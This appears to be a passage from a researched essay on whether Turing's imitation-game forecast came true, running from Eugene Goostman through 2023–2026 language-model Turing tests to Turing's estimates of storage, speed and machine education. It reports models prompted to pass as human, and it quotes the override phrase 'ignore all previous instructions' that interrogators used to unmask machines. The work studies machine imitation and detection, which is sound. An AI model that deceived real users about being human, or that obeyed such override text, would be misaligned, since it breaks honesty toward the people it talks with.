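Several critics objected to the Eugene Goostman character. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber pointed out that entrants in the Loebner contests had long given their programs built-in excuses, and that anyone slightly familiar with chatbots could unmask Eugene quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so at once. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, he opened by asking which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, and the program changed the subject.

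Warwick and Shah replied that any program that imitates human conversation needs some sort of character, and that Eugene did not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten conversations. Their account of the verdicts partly supports this reply. One judge took Eugene for an adult native speaker of English, so that judge was not making allowances for a foreign child. But four of the six judges who marked Eugene as human also marked it as a non-native speaker, which probably made its odd English easier to excuse.

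The character makes the result less impressive, but it does not disqualify Eugene under the forecast, because tricks count as part of the program. Proudfoot, writing in IEEE Spectrum, accepts that a machine may even pretend to be a foreigner who knows little about the local culture, but she denies that Eugene passed the test.

Shanahan objected that Turing never made 30 per cent the pass mark. This is a good objection to the university's announcement, but not to using 30 per cent to check the forecast. Shanahan also thought that a test of human-level intelligence would need much longer conversations. The organisers answered that longer tests might well be stronger, but that Turing had said five minutes.

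How the games were run is a more serious problem. Turing's human witness is supposed to help the interrogator, but the organisers asked theirs only to be themselves and gave them no incentive to be recognised as human. When a judge asked one witness "are you a computer?", the witness answered "What do you think?" Many of the human witnesses wrote short, dull replies, which Warwick and Shah think helped the program.

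Some judges did not question the witnesses very hard, and several used up their few exchanges on the weather. In all ten printed conversations, Eugene asked where the judge came from, often in nearly the same words, and most judges answered. Each judge met the program only once, so could not notice the repetition. Still, one judge who marked Eugene as human was a robotics expert, so inexperience does not explain every mistake.

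The claim to be first is also doubtful, since PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991. Warwick's announcement addressed this point in advance by saying that the earlier contests had set the topics beforehand. That is a fair answer for 1991, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program Cleverbot also fooled more than half of its judges at a demonstration in 2011. At the Royal Society three years later, Cleverbot came last, with 7 per cent. Such a large drop suggests that the result of a single event depends heavily on the judges, the human witnesses and the rules.

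### The verdicts for 2000 and 2014

Turing's forecast was wrong at its deadline, 31 December 2000. No program was then known to have limited interrogators to 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes of unrestricted conversation, and in the one contest that set out to check the figure, judges were right about 90 per cent of the time. The newspaper did not say how many judges there were, but even if only four had given ten verdicts each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a score of 90 per cent would have been about 77 to 96 per cent, entirely above Turing's limit.

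Turing forecast what people would be able to do by about 2000, and nobody had shown that they could do it, although the Loebner contests attracted hobbyists and a large laboratory might have done better if it had tried. Moor concluded that the 2000 contest had disconfirmed the prediction. The philosopher Larry Hauser, in *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), called it an "abject failure" and took the failure as evidence that the test was not too easy.

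The 2014 event did not show that a program had reached Turing's level. Thirty judges were too few to establish it, and the most natural reading of their verdicts gives a right-identification rate of 78 per cent. Eugene's true rate could have been 70 per cent or lower, because the interval includes that figure, but the burden of proof was on those claiming success. Even a clear success in 2014 would have come more than thirteen years late, which does not fit "about fifty years".

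## Checking Turing's forecast against language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began testing language models in versions of Turing's game in 2023. These programs can answer almost any question in fluent prose, which the chatbots at the Loebner contests could not do. But a commercial model with no special instructions writes like a helpful assistant and readily admits to being a machine. Testers therefore give it a persona prompt, and the main dispute about the results is how much of a model's success is due to that prompt.

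### One witness at a time

The largest test was an online game described in *Human or Not?* (2023), in which more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in the first month. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it was. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, 73 per cent when the partner was human and 60 per cent when it was a bot. With people and bots weighted equally, the right-identification rate is 66.5 per cent. The overall figure is slightly higher because about three in five partners must have been human.

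That is below Turing's limit of 70 per cent, and there were too many games for luck to explain it. But players had only two minutes, and they had to take turns and send short messages before a timer ran out. The bots had invented life stories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left in the middle of a game. All this made the game easier for the machines than the one in Turing's forecast.

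Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, kept to Turing's five minutes of questioning. In their first test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, an interrogator exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with one witness. Interrogators took GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt. They took ELIZA for a human in 22 per cent and real people in 66 per cent. If GPT-4 and human witnesses are weighted equally, interrogators identified the witness correctly 58 per cent of the time. However, GPT-4's 49.7 per cent came from the best of several prompts, so luck may have raised it.

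The test they published in 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, removes that doubt. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person played a single game. One group acted as human witnesses, and the other four were interrogators, each questioning one kind of witness: GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent, which gives a right-identification rate of 56.5 per cent. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 50 to 63 per cent, all below Turing's limit.

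ELIZA's rates in these two tests were 72 and 72.5 per cent, narrowly missing Turing's level. It came that close because the interrogators mistook a third of the real people for machines. GPT-4 and ELIZA still scored very differently, so the interrogators could tell a good imitation from a poor one.

### Two witnesses side by side

Early language models did badly in three-party tests. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites experiments in which interrogators spotted older models more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen's own study, published in PNAS in May 2026, is the most important evidence on Turing's forecast. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses before running the experiments.

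The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was human. Interrogators could stop early, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes. Each interrogator faced a different kind of machine in each game, so no model's score depended on a few very active interrogators.

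Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, each with and without a persona. The persona prompt told the model to reply as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also supplied background that the human players would share, such as recent news and, for the undergraduates, the psychology courses then on offer. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models after trying five prompts on seven models, then tested those choices in new games, which guards against a result that came from luck in the selection. They also tested ELIZA and, with the plain prompt, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

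The table combines the two groups of players, with Wilson intervals for the right-identification rate.

| Machine | Games | Win rate | Right-identification rate | 95% interval | Turing's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 73% | 27% | 22.1–32.9% | Reached |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 247 | 56% | 44% | 37.7–50.0% | Reached |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 123 | 38% | 62% | 53.0–69.9% | Reached, just |
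| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 141 | 35% | 65% | 56.4–72.0% | Inconclusive |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 77% | 68.8–83.1% | Inconclusive |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 125 | 22% | 78% | 70.4–84.7% | Missed, just |

These rates come from the counts of wins and losses. Jones and Bergen report win rates of 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt and 21 per cent for GPT-4o, which would mean interrogators were right 64 and 79 per cent of the time. The differences don't affect the verdicts.

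With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing had forecast. Interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result held in both groups of players, with undergraduates right 31 per cent of the time and Prolific players 24 per cent. LLaMa's results differed more between the groups, with undergraduates right 55 per cent of the time and Prolific players 35 per cent, but both figures are well below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast.

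*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) cites another attempt at a three-party test that had a different result, and concludes that none of the tests it reviewed followed Turing's original instructions. Conflicting results weaken the claim that language models in general pass the Turing test, but one successful program is enough to fulfil Turing's forecast.

### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen's players conversed in English, the most common language in the models' training text. Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected Finnish to be harder for the models, because far less Finnish text is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They preregistered a prediction that Finnish judges would identify the machine more often than chance.

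In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report on their May 2026 test of ChatGPT 5.2. Each of the 36 people who completed it judged one pair of witnesses while acting as the human witness for another participant. Judges sent one question at a time to both witnesses, saw the two answers together, and had to ask at least three questions. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

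In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The right-identification rate is 47 per cent if the undecided judges count as wrong, 52 per cent if they are excluded, and 51 per cent if half of them count as right. All three rates are far below Turing's 70 per cent. Thirty-six games is a small sample, but the 95 per cent interval around 17 out of 33 runs from 35 to 67 per cent, which is still below 70.

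The software helped the machine by telling it to write about as many words as the human witness had written, which removed one clue that might have exposed it. A machine in Turing's game would have had to judge the length for itself. The judges also had little at stake, because the only reward was a raffle for four gift cards. Neither point seems large enough to close a gap of nearly twenty percentage points, but both weaken the Finnish result.

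### Does the persona prompt do the work?

The most common objection to these results is that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the persona prompt. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the prompt and about half that share without it. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that real people might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

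They reply that every program needs instructions. ELIZA's behaviour also came from rules that a person had written, and a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI system. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would remove the objection to the prompt.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, have partly tried this. They used the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games to build a score for how human a conversation looks, and trained seven openly available models to raise it. In side-by-side chats with a trained model and another model, people more often found the trained one human-like. However, every model in that comparison had a persona prompt, so the experiment shows that training can add to a persona but not that it can replace one.

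The Finnish test bears more directly on Bergen's doubt. Instead of writing a character for the model themselves, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players had read and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. Apart from the instruction about length, they used what it wrote, and the judges did no better than chance. The researchers still had to ask for the prompt, but the newer model produced the instructions for appearing human.

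Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because a machine that wins more than half its games must seem more human than most of the real people it competes against. But if interrogators wrongly believe that only people use slang, a machine that uses a lot of it will beat real people who don't. The win rate measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, as Jones and Bergen say elsewhere in the paper.

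The objection matters for what the test shows about intelligence, but it does little damage to Turing's forecast, which allows such tricks. The runs with the plain prompt also came close to fulfilling the forecast, though only the persona prompt made the success clear. With the plain prompt, both models won fewer than 50 per cent of their games. LLaMa's 38 per cent is narrowly above the 30 per cent that Turing's forecast requires, even allowing for chance, while GPT-4.5's 35 per cent is too close to 30 to be conclusive. Among Prolific players, LLaMa won 47 per cent of its games and GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent, but among undergraduates they won 26 and 28 per cent.

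### Which questions expose a machine

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators mostly made small talk, asking about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of games and about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50 per cent. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, with questions like the sum and chess problem in Turing's sample dialogue.

Popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models were trained on that writing. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the machine's prompt with a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators did either, and those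 who did may have been better at the game anyway, so the figures don't prove that these tactics caused the higher accuracy.

The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts show a similar pattern. The most common reasons concerned the witness's style, such as a typing error or a casual phrase. Verdicts were more accurate when the interrogator noticed that the witness kept answering with another question, or did not know something any AI system should know, which was good evidence that the witness was human. In Turing's time, one would have expected ignorance to suggest a machine, except in arithmetic, where Turing thought a machine would have to fake mistakes.

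Several interrogators picked ELIZA over a real person as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude for an AI. This helps explain how a program from 1966 could do as well as GPT-4o with a plain prompt. People who use polite assistants every day have learned to expect politeness from machines. A player in 2000 would not have had that expectation, so ELIZA's 23 per cent does not show how it would have done at Turing's deadline.

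Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 question-and-answer exchanges from Finland by the kind of clue the judge relied on. Judges who relied on language, such as slang, grammar or spelling, were wrong considerably more often than right. They did better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings, and best when they used what they knew about how language models behave, although this last result is statistically uncertain. Half of the judges began with language. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and based the decision on a missing comma and a colloquial verb.

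In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones describe two similar mistakes. One judge was completely confident that a human witness was a machine, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring crisps and guacamole to a Thanksgiving dinner with friends. Another was equally certain that GPT-4o was a person because it wrote "hbu" for "how about you" and "prob" for "probably".

There is good evidence that conversations still contain clues to which witness is human. Hasan and colleagues took 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, leaving out the shortest conversations, and asked GPT-5 to identify the human. It was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the people who had played those games. They then had GPT-5 rate each conversation on 32 traits. A simple statistical formula trained on these ratings told people from machines 77 per cent of the time. Brief replies that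 didn't over-explain were the strongest sign of a human, followed by small typing errors. Friendly follow-up questions were a sign of a machine, and slang was a weak one. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that the best language model picked out the human witness 78 per cent of the time in another set of paired conversations.

### Longer interviews

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific players and games fixed at 15 minutes to find out whether more time would help interrogators. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, LLaMa 84 of 151 and ELIZA 16 of 95, so interrogators were right 41, 44 and 83 per cent of the time respectively.

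*A Rigorous Turing Test* points out that nobody can tell whether GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 because it was a different model or because the games were longer. LLaMa is a better comparison because it played both lengths. Against Prolific players, it won 65 per cent of its five-minute games and 56 per cent of its 15-minute games. The drop could be chance, but interrogators in the five-minute study also did better against LLaMa when games ran longer. Extra time probably helps interrogators a little, but not nearly enough to make them 70 per cent correct. ELIZA's win rate against Prolific players fell from 27 to 17 per cent, which put it clearly below Turing's 30 per cent.

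Turing said in 1952 that a machine would have no chance for at least a century. Interrogators in the 15-minute games could ask anything, so on the loosest reading of his remark, he was too pessimistic.

### Practised and expert interrogators

Experts might still be able to identify a machine by asking about their own field. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers asked about things that a person learns through physical experience.

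Players in Jones and Bergen's study who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did not do consistently better, whether they were undergraduates or Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists, and they list expert judges and practice with feedback as experiments still to be done.

The evidence on whether people get better at judging with practice is mixed. In the 2023 test, where players learned the witness's identity after every round, accuracy rose with the number of games played and with knowledge of language models. Players may have learned from practice, or those who were good at the game may have kept playing. Rathi and colleagues had 50 people each judge 50 transcripts of earlier games without telling them whether they were right, and their accuracy did not improve.

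In the same experiment, interrogators gained little from asking their own questions. Those who questioned a person or a machine themselves were right 71 per cent of the time about people and 60 per cent about machines, or 65.5 per cent on average. People who only read the conversations were right 73 and 53 per cent of the time, or 63 per cent on average, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Most of the machines were versions of GPT-4o, given nine different prompts, and one was ELIZA. Readers judged the version that wrote casually and made spelling mistakes to be human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people.

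Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked more than 3,800 people to pick the human answer from pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, where a person had written one and a model the other. The results bear only indirectly on Turing's game because the test used single answers rather than conversations. People were right roughly 71 to 78 per cent of the time against GPT-4 but only about 55 to 58 per cent against GPT-5. These are ranges because the paper reports a measure of sensitivity, which can be converted to accuracy in different ways. GPT-5 did better than people at the same task, with about 84 to 92 per cent accuracy, and a simple formula that used features such as punctuation and typing errors reached 92.5 per cent.

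A well-trained interrogator could therefore quite possibly identify the machines that fool ordinary players more than 70 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown this in live games, and it would not affect the 1950 forecast, which is only about average interrogators.

### Imitating one person, and speaking aloud

A machine that can pass for a human may still fail to pass for a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues each chatted with the author and the system together for up to ten minutes and had to say which was the author. Thirteen (65 per cent) were right. The 95 per cent interval runs from 43 to 82 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system reached Turing's level in this harder game.

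The rules also helped the machine avoid detection. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. A friend who could ask about a shared holiday would presumably be better at spotting the machine. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another project, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person being imitated was to have written them. The imitations fooled strangers far more easily than they fooled people who knew that person.

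Speech is still a weakness for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73 per cent of the time overall. They were right about 70 per cent of the dialogues between two people and 84 per cent of those between a person and a machine. Averaging the two rates gives a right-identification rate of 77 per cent, above Turing's limit. Turing deliberately kept voices out of the game, so the result doesn't count against his forecast.

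Di Maio and colleagues ran a group version of the test in which 17 people and 19 language models met in chat rooms of four for three minutes, and everyone then had to say who was human. Some models still passed for people. The result is not comparable with Turing's figure because the experiment involved so few people and had no fixed interrogator.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The best-known wager on the Turing test has much harder terms than the 1950 forecast. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Under their rules, three judges each interview one program and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. To pass, the program must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must place it at least level with two of the three people.

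In a five-minute test with two witnesses, an interrogator has two and a half minutes for each, so two hours is 48 times as long. The Finnish games, which lasted up to 100 minutes, come closest in length, but their judges typically asked only about five questions. Jones and Bergen agree that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting. Kapor doubted that a machine would win mainly because he thought human knowledge depends on having a body, and the climbers' test suggests that a long interview might expose that weakness.

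The bet's result will also depend heavily on chance, because there are only three judges. If p is the chance that a judge takes the program for a human, and the judges decide independently, the chance of fooling at least two of the three is 3p² − 2p³. A program that fools half of all judges would meet this condition half the time. One that fools only 30 per cent would still meet it about one time in five, and one that fools 75 per cent would fail about one time in six. The result will be weaker evidence about what machines can do than a study with hundreds of games, but better evidence about long conversations.

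### When the forecast came true

When Turing's forecast was first met depends on how strictly one reads it. In each row of the table, interrogators made the correct identification no more than 70 per cent of the time.

| Reading | First test to meet it | Year | Right-identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes, one witness | *Human or Not?* | 2023 | 66.5% |
| Five minutes, one witness, best of several prompts | *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* | 2023 | 58% |
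| Five minutes, one witness, new interrogators | *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | 2024 | 56.5% |
| Five minutes, two witnesses, persona prompt | Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 27% |
| Five minutes, two witnesses, plain prompt | Jones and Bergen, LLaMa-3.1 | 2025 | 62% |
| Fifteen minutes, two witnesses, persona prompt | Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 | 2026 | 41% |

The five-minute studies with two witnesses are dated 2025 because Jones and Bergen released their results that year, before the journal published them. The studies were the first sound test of the game Turing described in 1950, so 2025 is the best date for his forecast coming true. He predicted that it would take about fifty years, and it took about seventy-five.

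The human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's study tried to show that they were human, but neither they nor the interrogators were rewarded for succeeding, so someone who insists on every detail of Turing's rules could say that his forecast has still not been met. Better-motivated players would probably have done better, but the forecast would fail only if they raised the right-identification rate against GPT-4.5 from 27 per cent to more than 70. Even when interviews were three times as long, the rate stayed well below 50 per cent.

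## Checking the reasoning behind Turing's date

Turing's forecast came true about twenty-five years late. He gave his reasoning for it in the last section of his 1950 paper, where he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. If he had, he said, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in opposing views. He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He also estimated how much storage the machine would need, how fast it would have to run and how long people would take to program it.

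### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. About sixty workers, keeping at it for fifty years, might therefore finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The sum is

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

which just covers the 10⁹ binary digits he allowed the machine. It leaves no Sundays off, but at 300 days a year the total is still 0.9 × 10⁹, close enough for an estimate of "about sixty".

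Turing assumed fifty years in this calculation and worked out that the job would need sixty workers, so the calculation does not produce the date. The job amounts to 3,000 years of one person's work, which 600 people could do in five years or six people in five hundred. Nothing else in the paper yields a date either. Turing probably picked a round half-century ending near 2000 and then checked that the work would fit into it.

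The calculation also counts only the labour of writing the program, and assumes that the programmers know what to write. Turing addressed this problem in his radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer has too little paper, which stands for storage, and would not know what to put on it. Turing called the shortage of paper a technical or financial problem at most, and ignorance of the subject a more fundamental one.

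The history of hand-written programs supports his view. The chatbots that competed for the Loebner Prize were more elaborate than ELIZA, but judges still identified them as machines. The best-known attempt to write down general knowledge by hand was Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff spent decades entering common sense as logical rules, and no program from the project has done notably well in Turing's game.

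Turing gave the figure of sixty workers to show why "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and then proposed teaching the machine instead.

### How much storage the game needs

Turing started from estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and leaned towards the lower ones. In a 1947 lecture, which Copeland reprints, he had already put the figure at about 10¹⁰ and hoped that a few million digits would allow real progress in a limited field such as chess. In 1950 he argued that the brain uses most of its capacity to keep visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man", whose conversation would not draw on visual memories. That is half the 2 × 10⁹ he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia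 Britannica*.

The Manchester computer held about 165,000 bits, though a few years earlier even a thousand had been very rare. Turing thought 10⁷ bits was practicable with existing techniques. Going from 165,000 bits to 10⁹ in fifty years required increasing storage about 6,000 times, which means doubling it every four years.

A good new home computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of working memory, almost exactly Turing's figure. Its hard disk held ten gigabytes or more, far above that figure.

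| Store | Binary digits | Compared with Turing's 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 1.65 × 10⁵ | 6,000 times smaller |
| Practicable in 1950, according to Turing | 10⁷ | 100 times smaller |
| Home computer in 2000, working memory (128 megabytes) | 1.07 × 10⁹ | About equal |
| Home computer in 2000, hard disk (10 gigabytes) | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 80 times larger |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 6.5 × 10¹² | 6,500 times larger |
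| The brain, on the estimates Turing cited | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ | 10 to a million times larger |

Turing was therefore right that computers of the size he wanted would exist by his deadline, but that size looks far too small. LLaMa-3.1-405B is the only successful model in Jones and Bergen's study whose developer has published its size. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and at 16 bits each they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 810 gigabytes.

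That much storage was enough for one machine, but the game may require far less. Meta built the model to write code, use several languages and answer examination questions, and a witness pretending to be an introverted 19-year-old needs none of these abilities. Engineers can also store each parameter in four bits, often with little loss of quality, which reduces the total to about 1.6 × 10¹² bits.

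Small programs also provide some evidence. ELIZA would take up a tiny part of 10⁹ bits, and it won only 23 per cent of its five-minute games. In 2019 OpenAI released a family of language models called GPT-2, the smallest of which has about 124 million parameters and needs about 2 × 10⁹ bits, twice Turing's figure. It writes grammatical English but soon becomes incoherent, which an interrogator would notice. Developers have since learned to make small models much more capable, so somebody may yet show that 10⁹ bits is enough. But so far the forecast has come true only on machines much larger than Turing expected.

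Turing's mistake was probably to take the lowest estimate for the brain and then only a tenth of that. Counting in powers of ten, LLaMa's size falls near the middle of the range he cited, so the middle would have been a better guide. This doesn't confirm any of the estimates, because a language model is not a brain.

Even so, storage explains little of the delay. Hard disks big enough to hold all of LLaMa's parameters were on sale to the public by about 2007, eighteen years before the forecast came true.

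### Why speed mattered more than Turing thought

Turing thought computers probably did not need to be any faster. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he counted this as a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed elsewhere. In the 1951 talk he again said that existing computers probably lacked the storage to imitate a brain but might well have the speed.

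The argument is weak because it compares a single machine part with a single nerve cell. Jefferson said in the 1952 broadcast that the brain has between 10 and 15 billion nerve cells. These can all work at the same time, while the computers Turing described obey one instruction after another. If imitating one action of one cell takes a single step, a machine a thousand times faster than a cell could keep up with a thousand cells, which falls short of 10 billion by a factor of ten million. If only a tenth of the brain mattered for conversation, the machine would still fall short by a factor of a million.

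Modern language models show how much arithmetic a convincing conversation has taken in practice. To produce a word, or a piece of a long word, LLaMa uses each of its roughly 400 billion parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations. A good home computer of 2000 could do around a billion operations a second, so it would have needed more than thirteen minutes for each word, longer than the five minutes Turing allowed for the whole conversation.

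A few people had access to much more powerful machines. ASCI White, which IBM built for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was the fastest computer in the world at the end of 2000. It performed about 5 × 10¹² operations a second on a standard test and had enough memory to hold the whole model. If it could have kept up that pace, it would have produced about six words a second, faster than most people type. So by Turing's deadline there was a computer that could have played the game well if the right numbers had been in its memory.

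Finding those numbers takes far more computation than using them. Meta estimates that training LLaMa-3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. ASCI White would have needed almost 250,000 years to do this, and the home computer about 1.2 billion years.

In the BBC discussion of January 1952, Turing came to see speed as the difficulty. Newman said that in an hour or two he could write a routine for the Manchester machine that would analyse every possible game of chess and find the best move, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. He thought it very unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster. Turing replied that this time factor was the one question that would "involve all the real technical difficulty". He thought the problem might be less bad than it looked, because brains think within a reasonable time.

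Newman was much too pessimistic about what engineers could achieve. The Pilot Model ACE, a computer based on Turing's own design, ran at one megahertz in 1950 and, according to Copeland, was for some time the fastest in the world. The fastest home computers of 2000 ran at a thousand megahertz and did far more in each cycle, and ASCI White had more than 8,000 processors working at once. But Turing made an even larger error in underestimating the job.

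### The child machine

Turing's quicker method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the part people had to write would be short. He assumed the education would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as heredity, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that would fix it.

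Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. A punishment would make the machine unlikely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to do so. In another paper from around 1951, reprinted by Copeland, Turing imagined a schoolmaster with one key for pleasure and one for pain. The schoolmaster was not to know how the machine worked. If something went wrong, a mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, but could take no part in the teaching.

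Turing also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough, because the information they give a pupil cannot exceed the number of them applied. He pictured a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every wrong guess, who would be very sore by the end. The method would be hopelessly slow for teaching a whole mind. If each press of a key conveys one binary digit, a schoolmaster pressing a key every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to convey 10⁹ digits.

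The machine therefore needed what Turing called "unemotional" channels, chiefly a language in which the teacher could give it facts and orders. In one possible design, the machine would have a built-in system of logic and would store each statement with its status, such as established fact, conjecture or something said by an authority. It would act automatically on any order that became established. If its established facts included "everything the teacher says is true", and the teacher said "Do your homework now", it would start its homework.

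Turing said he had taught a child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Copeland, in his introduction to the 1950 paper, takes this to mean the experiments that Turing did on paper and included in his 1948 report. The report described networks of simple units, rather like nerve cells, connected largely at random until training organised them.

### How language models learn

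Language models are also networks of simple units, and their parameters start out as random numbers. During the main stage of training, the computer works through a passage of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other programs give to its replies.

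Much of this matches what Turing proposed. The program people write by hand is short compared with what the model learns. Researchers try designs, keep those that learn well and vary them, which is his version of evolution. The ratings work like his rewards, because training makes a reply more probable if raters preferred it. Engineers save copies of a model during training and go back to one if something goes wrong, as his mechanic could. Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", as developers of language models are.

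The main stage of training also solves the "Casabianca" problem in a way that Turing did not describe. The text supplies the right answer at every word, so the model learns far more from each correction than a pupil who hears only yes or no. Nobody has to correct the machine by hand with two keys, because people had already written the text for other purposes.

The biggest difference is the amount of schooling. A person who heard and read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1 on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly fifty thousand times as much. Turing assumed that a machine would need about as much education as a child, which was wrong for the only method that has worked so far.

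The assumption was also hard to reconcile with Turing's own timetable. If each machine needed a twenty-year upbringing, an experimenter who taught them one after another could have finished only two by 2000, and Turing expected to need several attempts. He could have avoided this problem by teaching many machines at once or teaching them faster than children, but he discussed neither.

Language models differ from the child machine in other ways too. They do not label statements as facts or conjectures, and they have no built-in logic for handling orders. Their parameters normally stay fixed after training, so they do not keep learning from one conversation to the next as a pupil would. Turing used Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, to argue that a machine could be educated without eyes or legs as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. The main stage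 of training a language model lacks this two-way communication, because the model processes text without a teacher to answer its questions.

Turing suggested beginning either with an abstract activity such as chess, or by giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He was unsure which was better. LLaMa-3.1 learned English from text alone.

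### What made the forecast late

Turing was right that computers would have 10⁹ bits of storage by the date he gave, and that teaching a machine would succeed where programming everything by hand would not. He was wrong about how much teaching a machine would need and, on present evidence, about how much storage it would need to play the imitation game. His most serious mistake was about speed. He estimated storage and programmers' time, but never how many operations a machine would need to carry out to learn.

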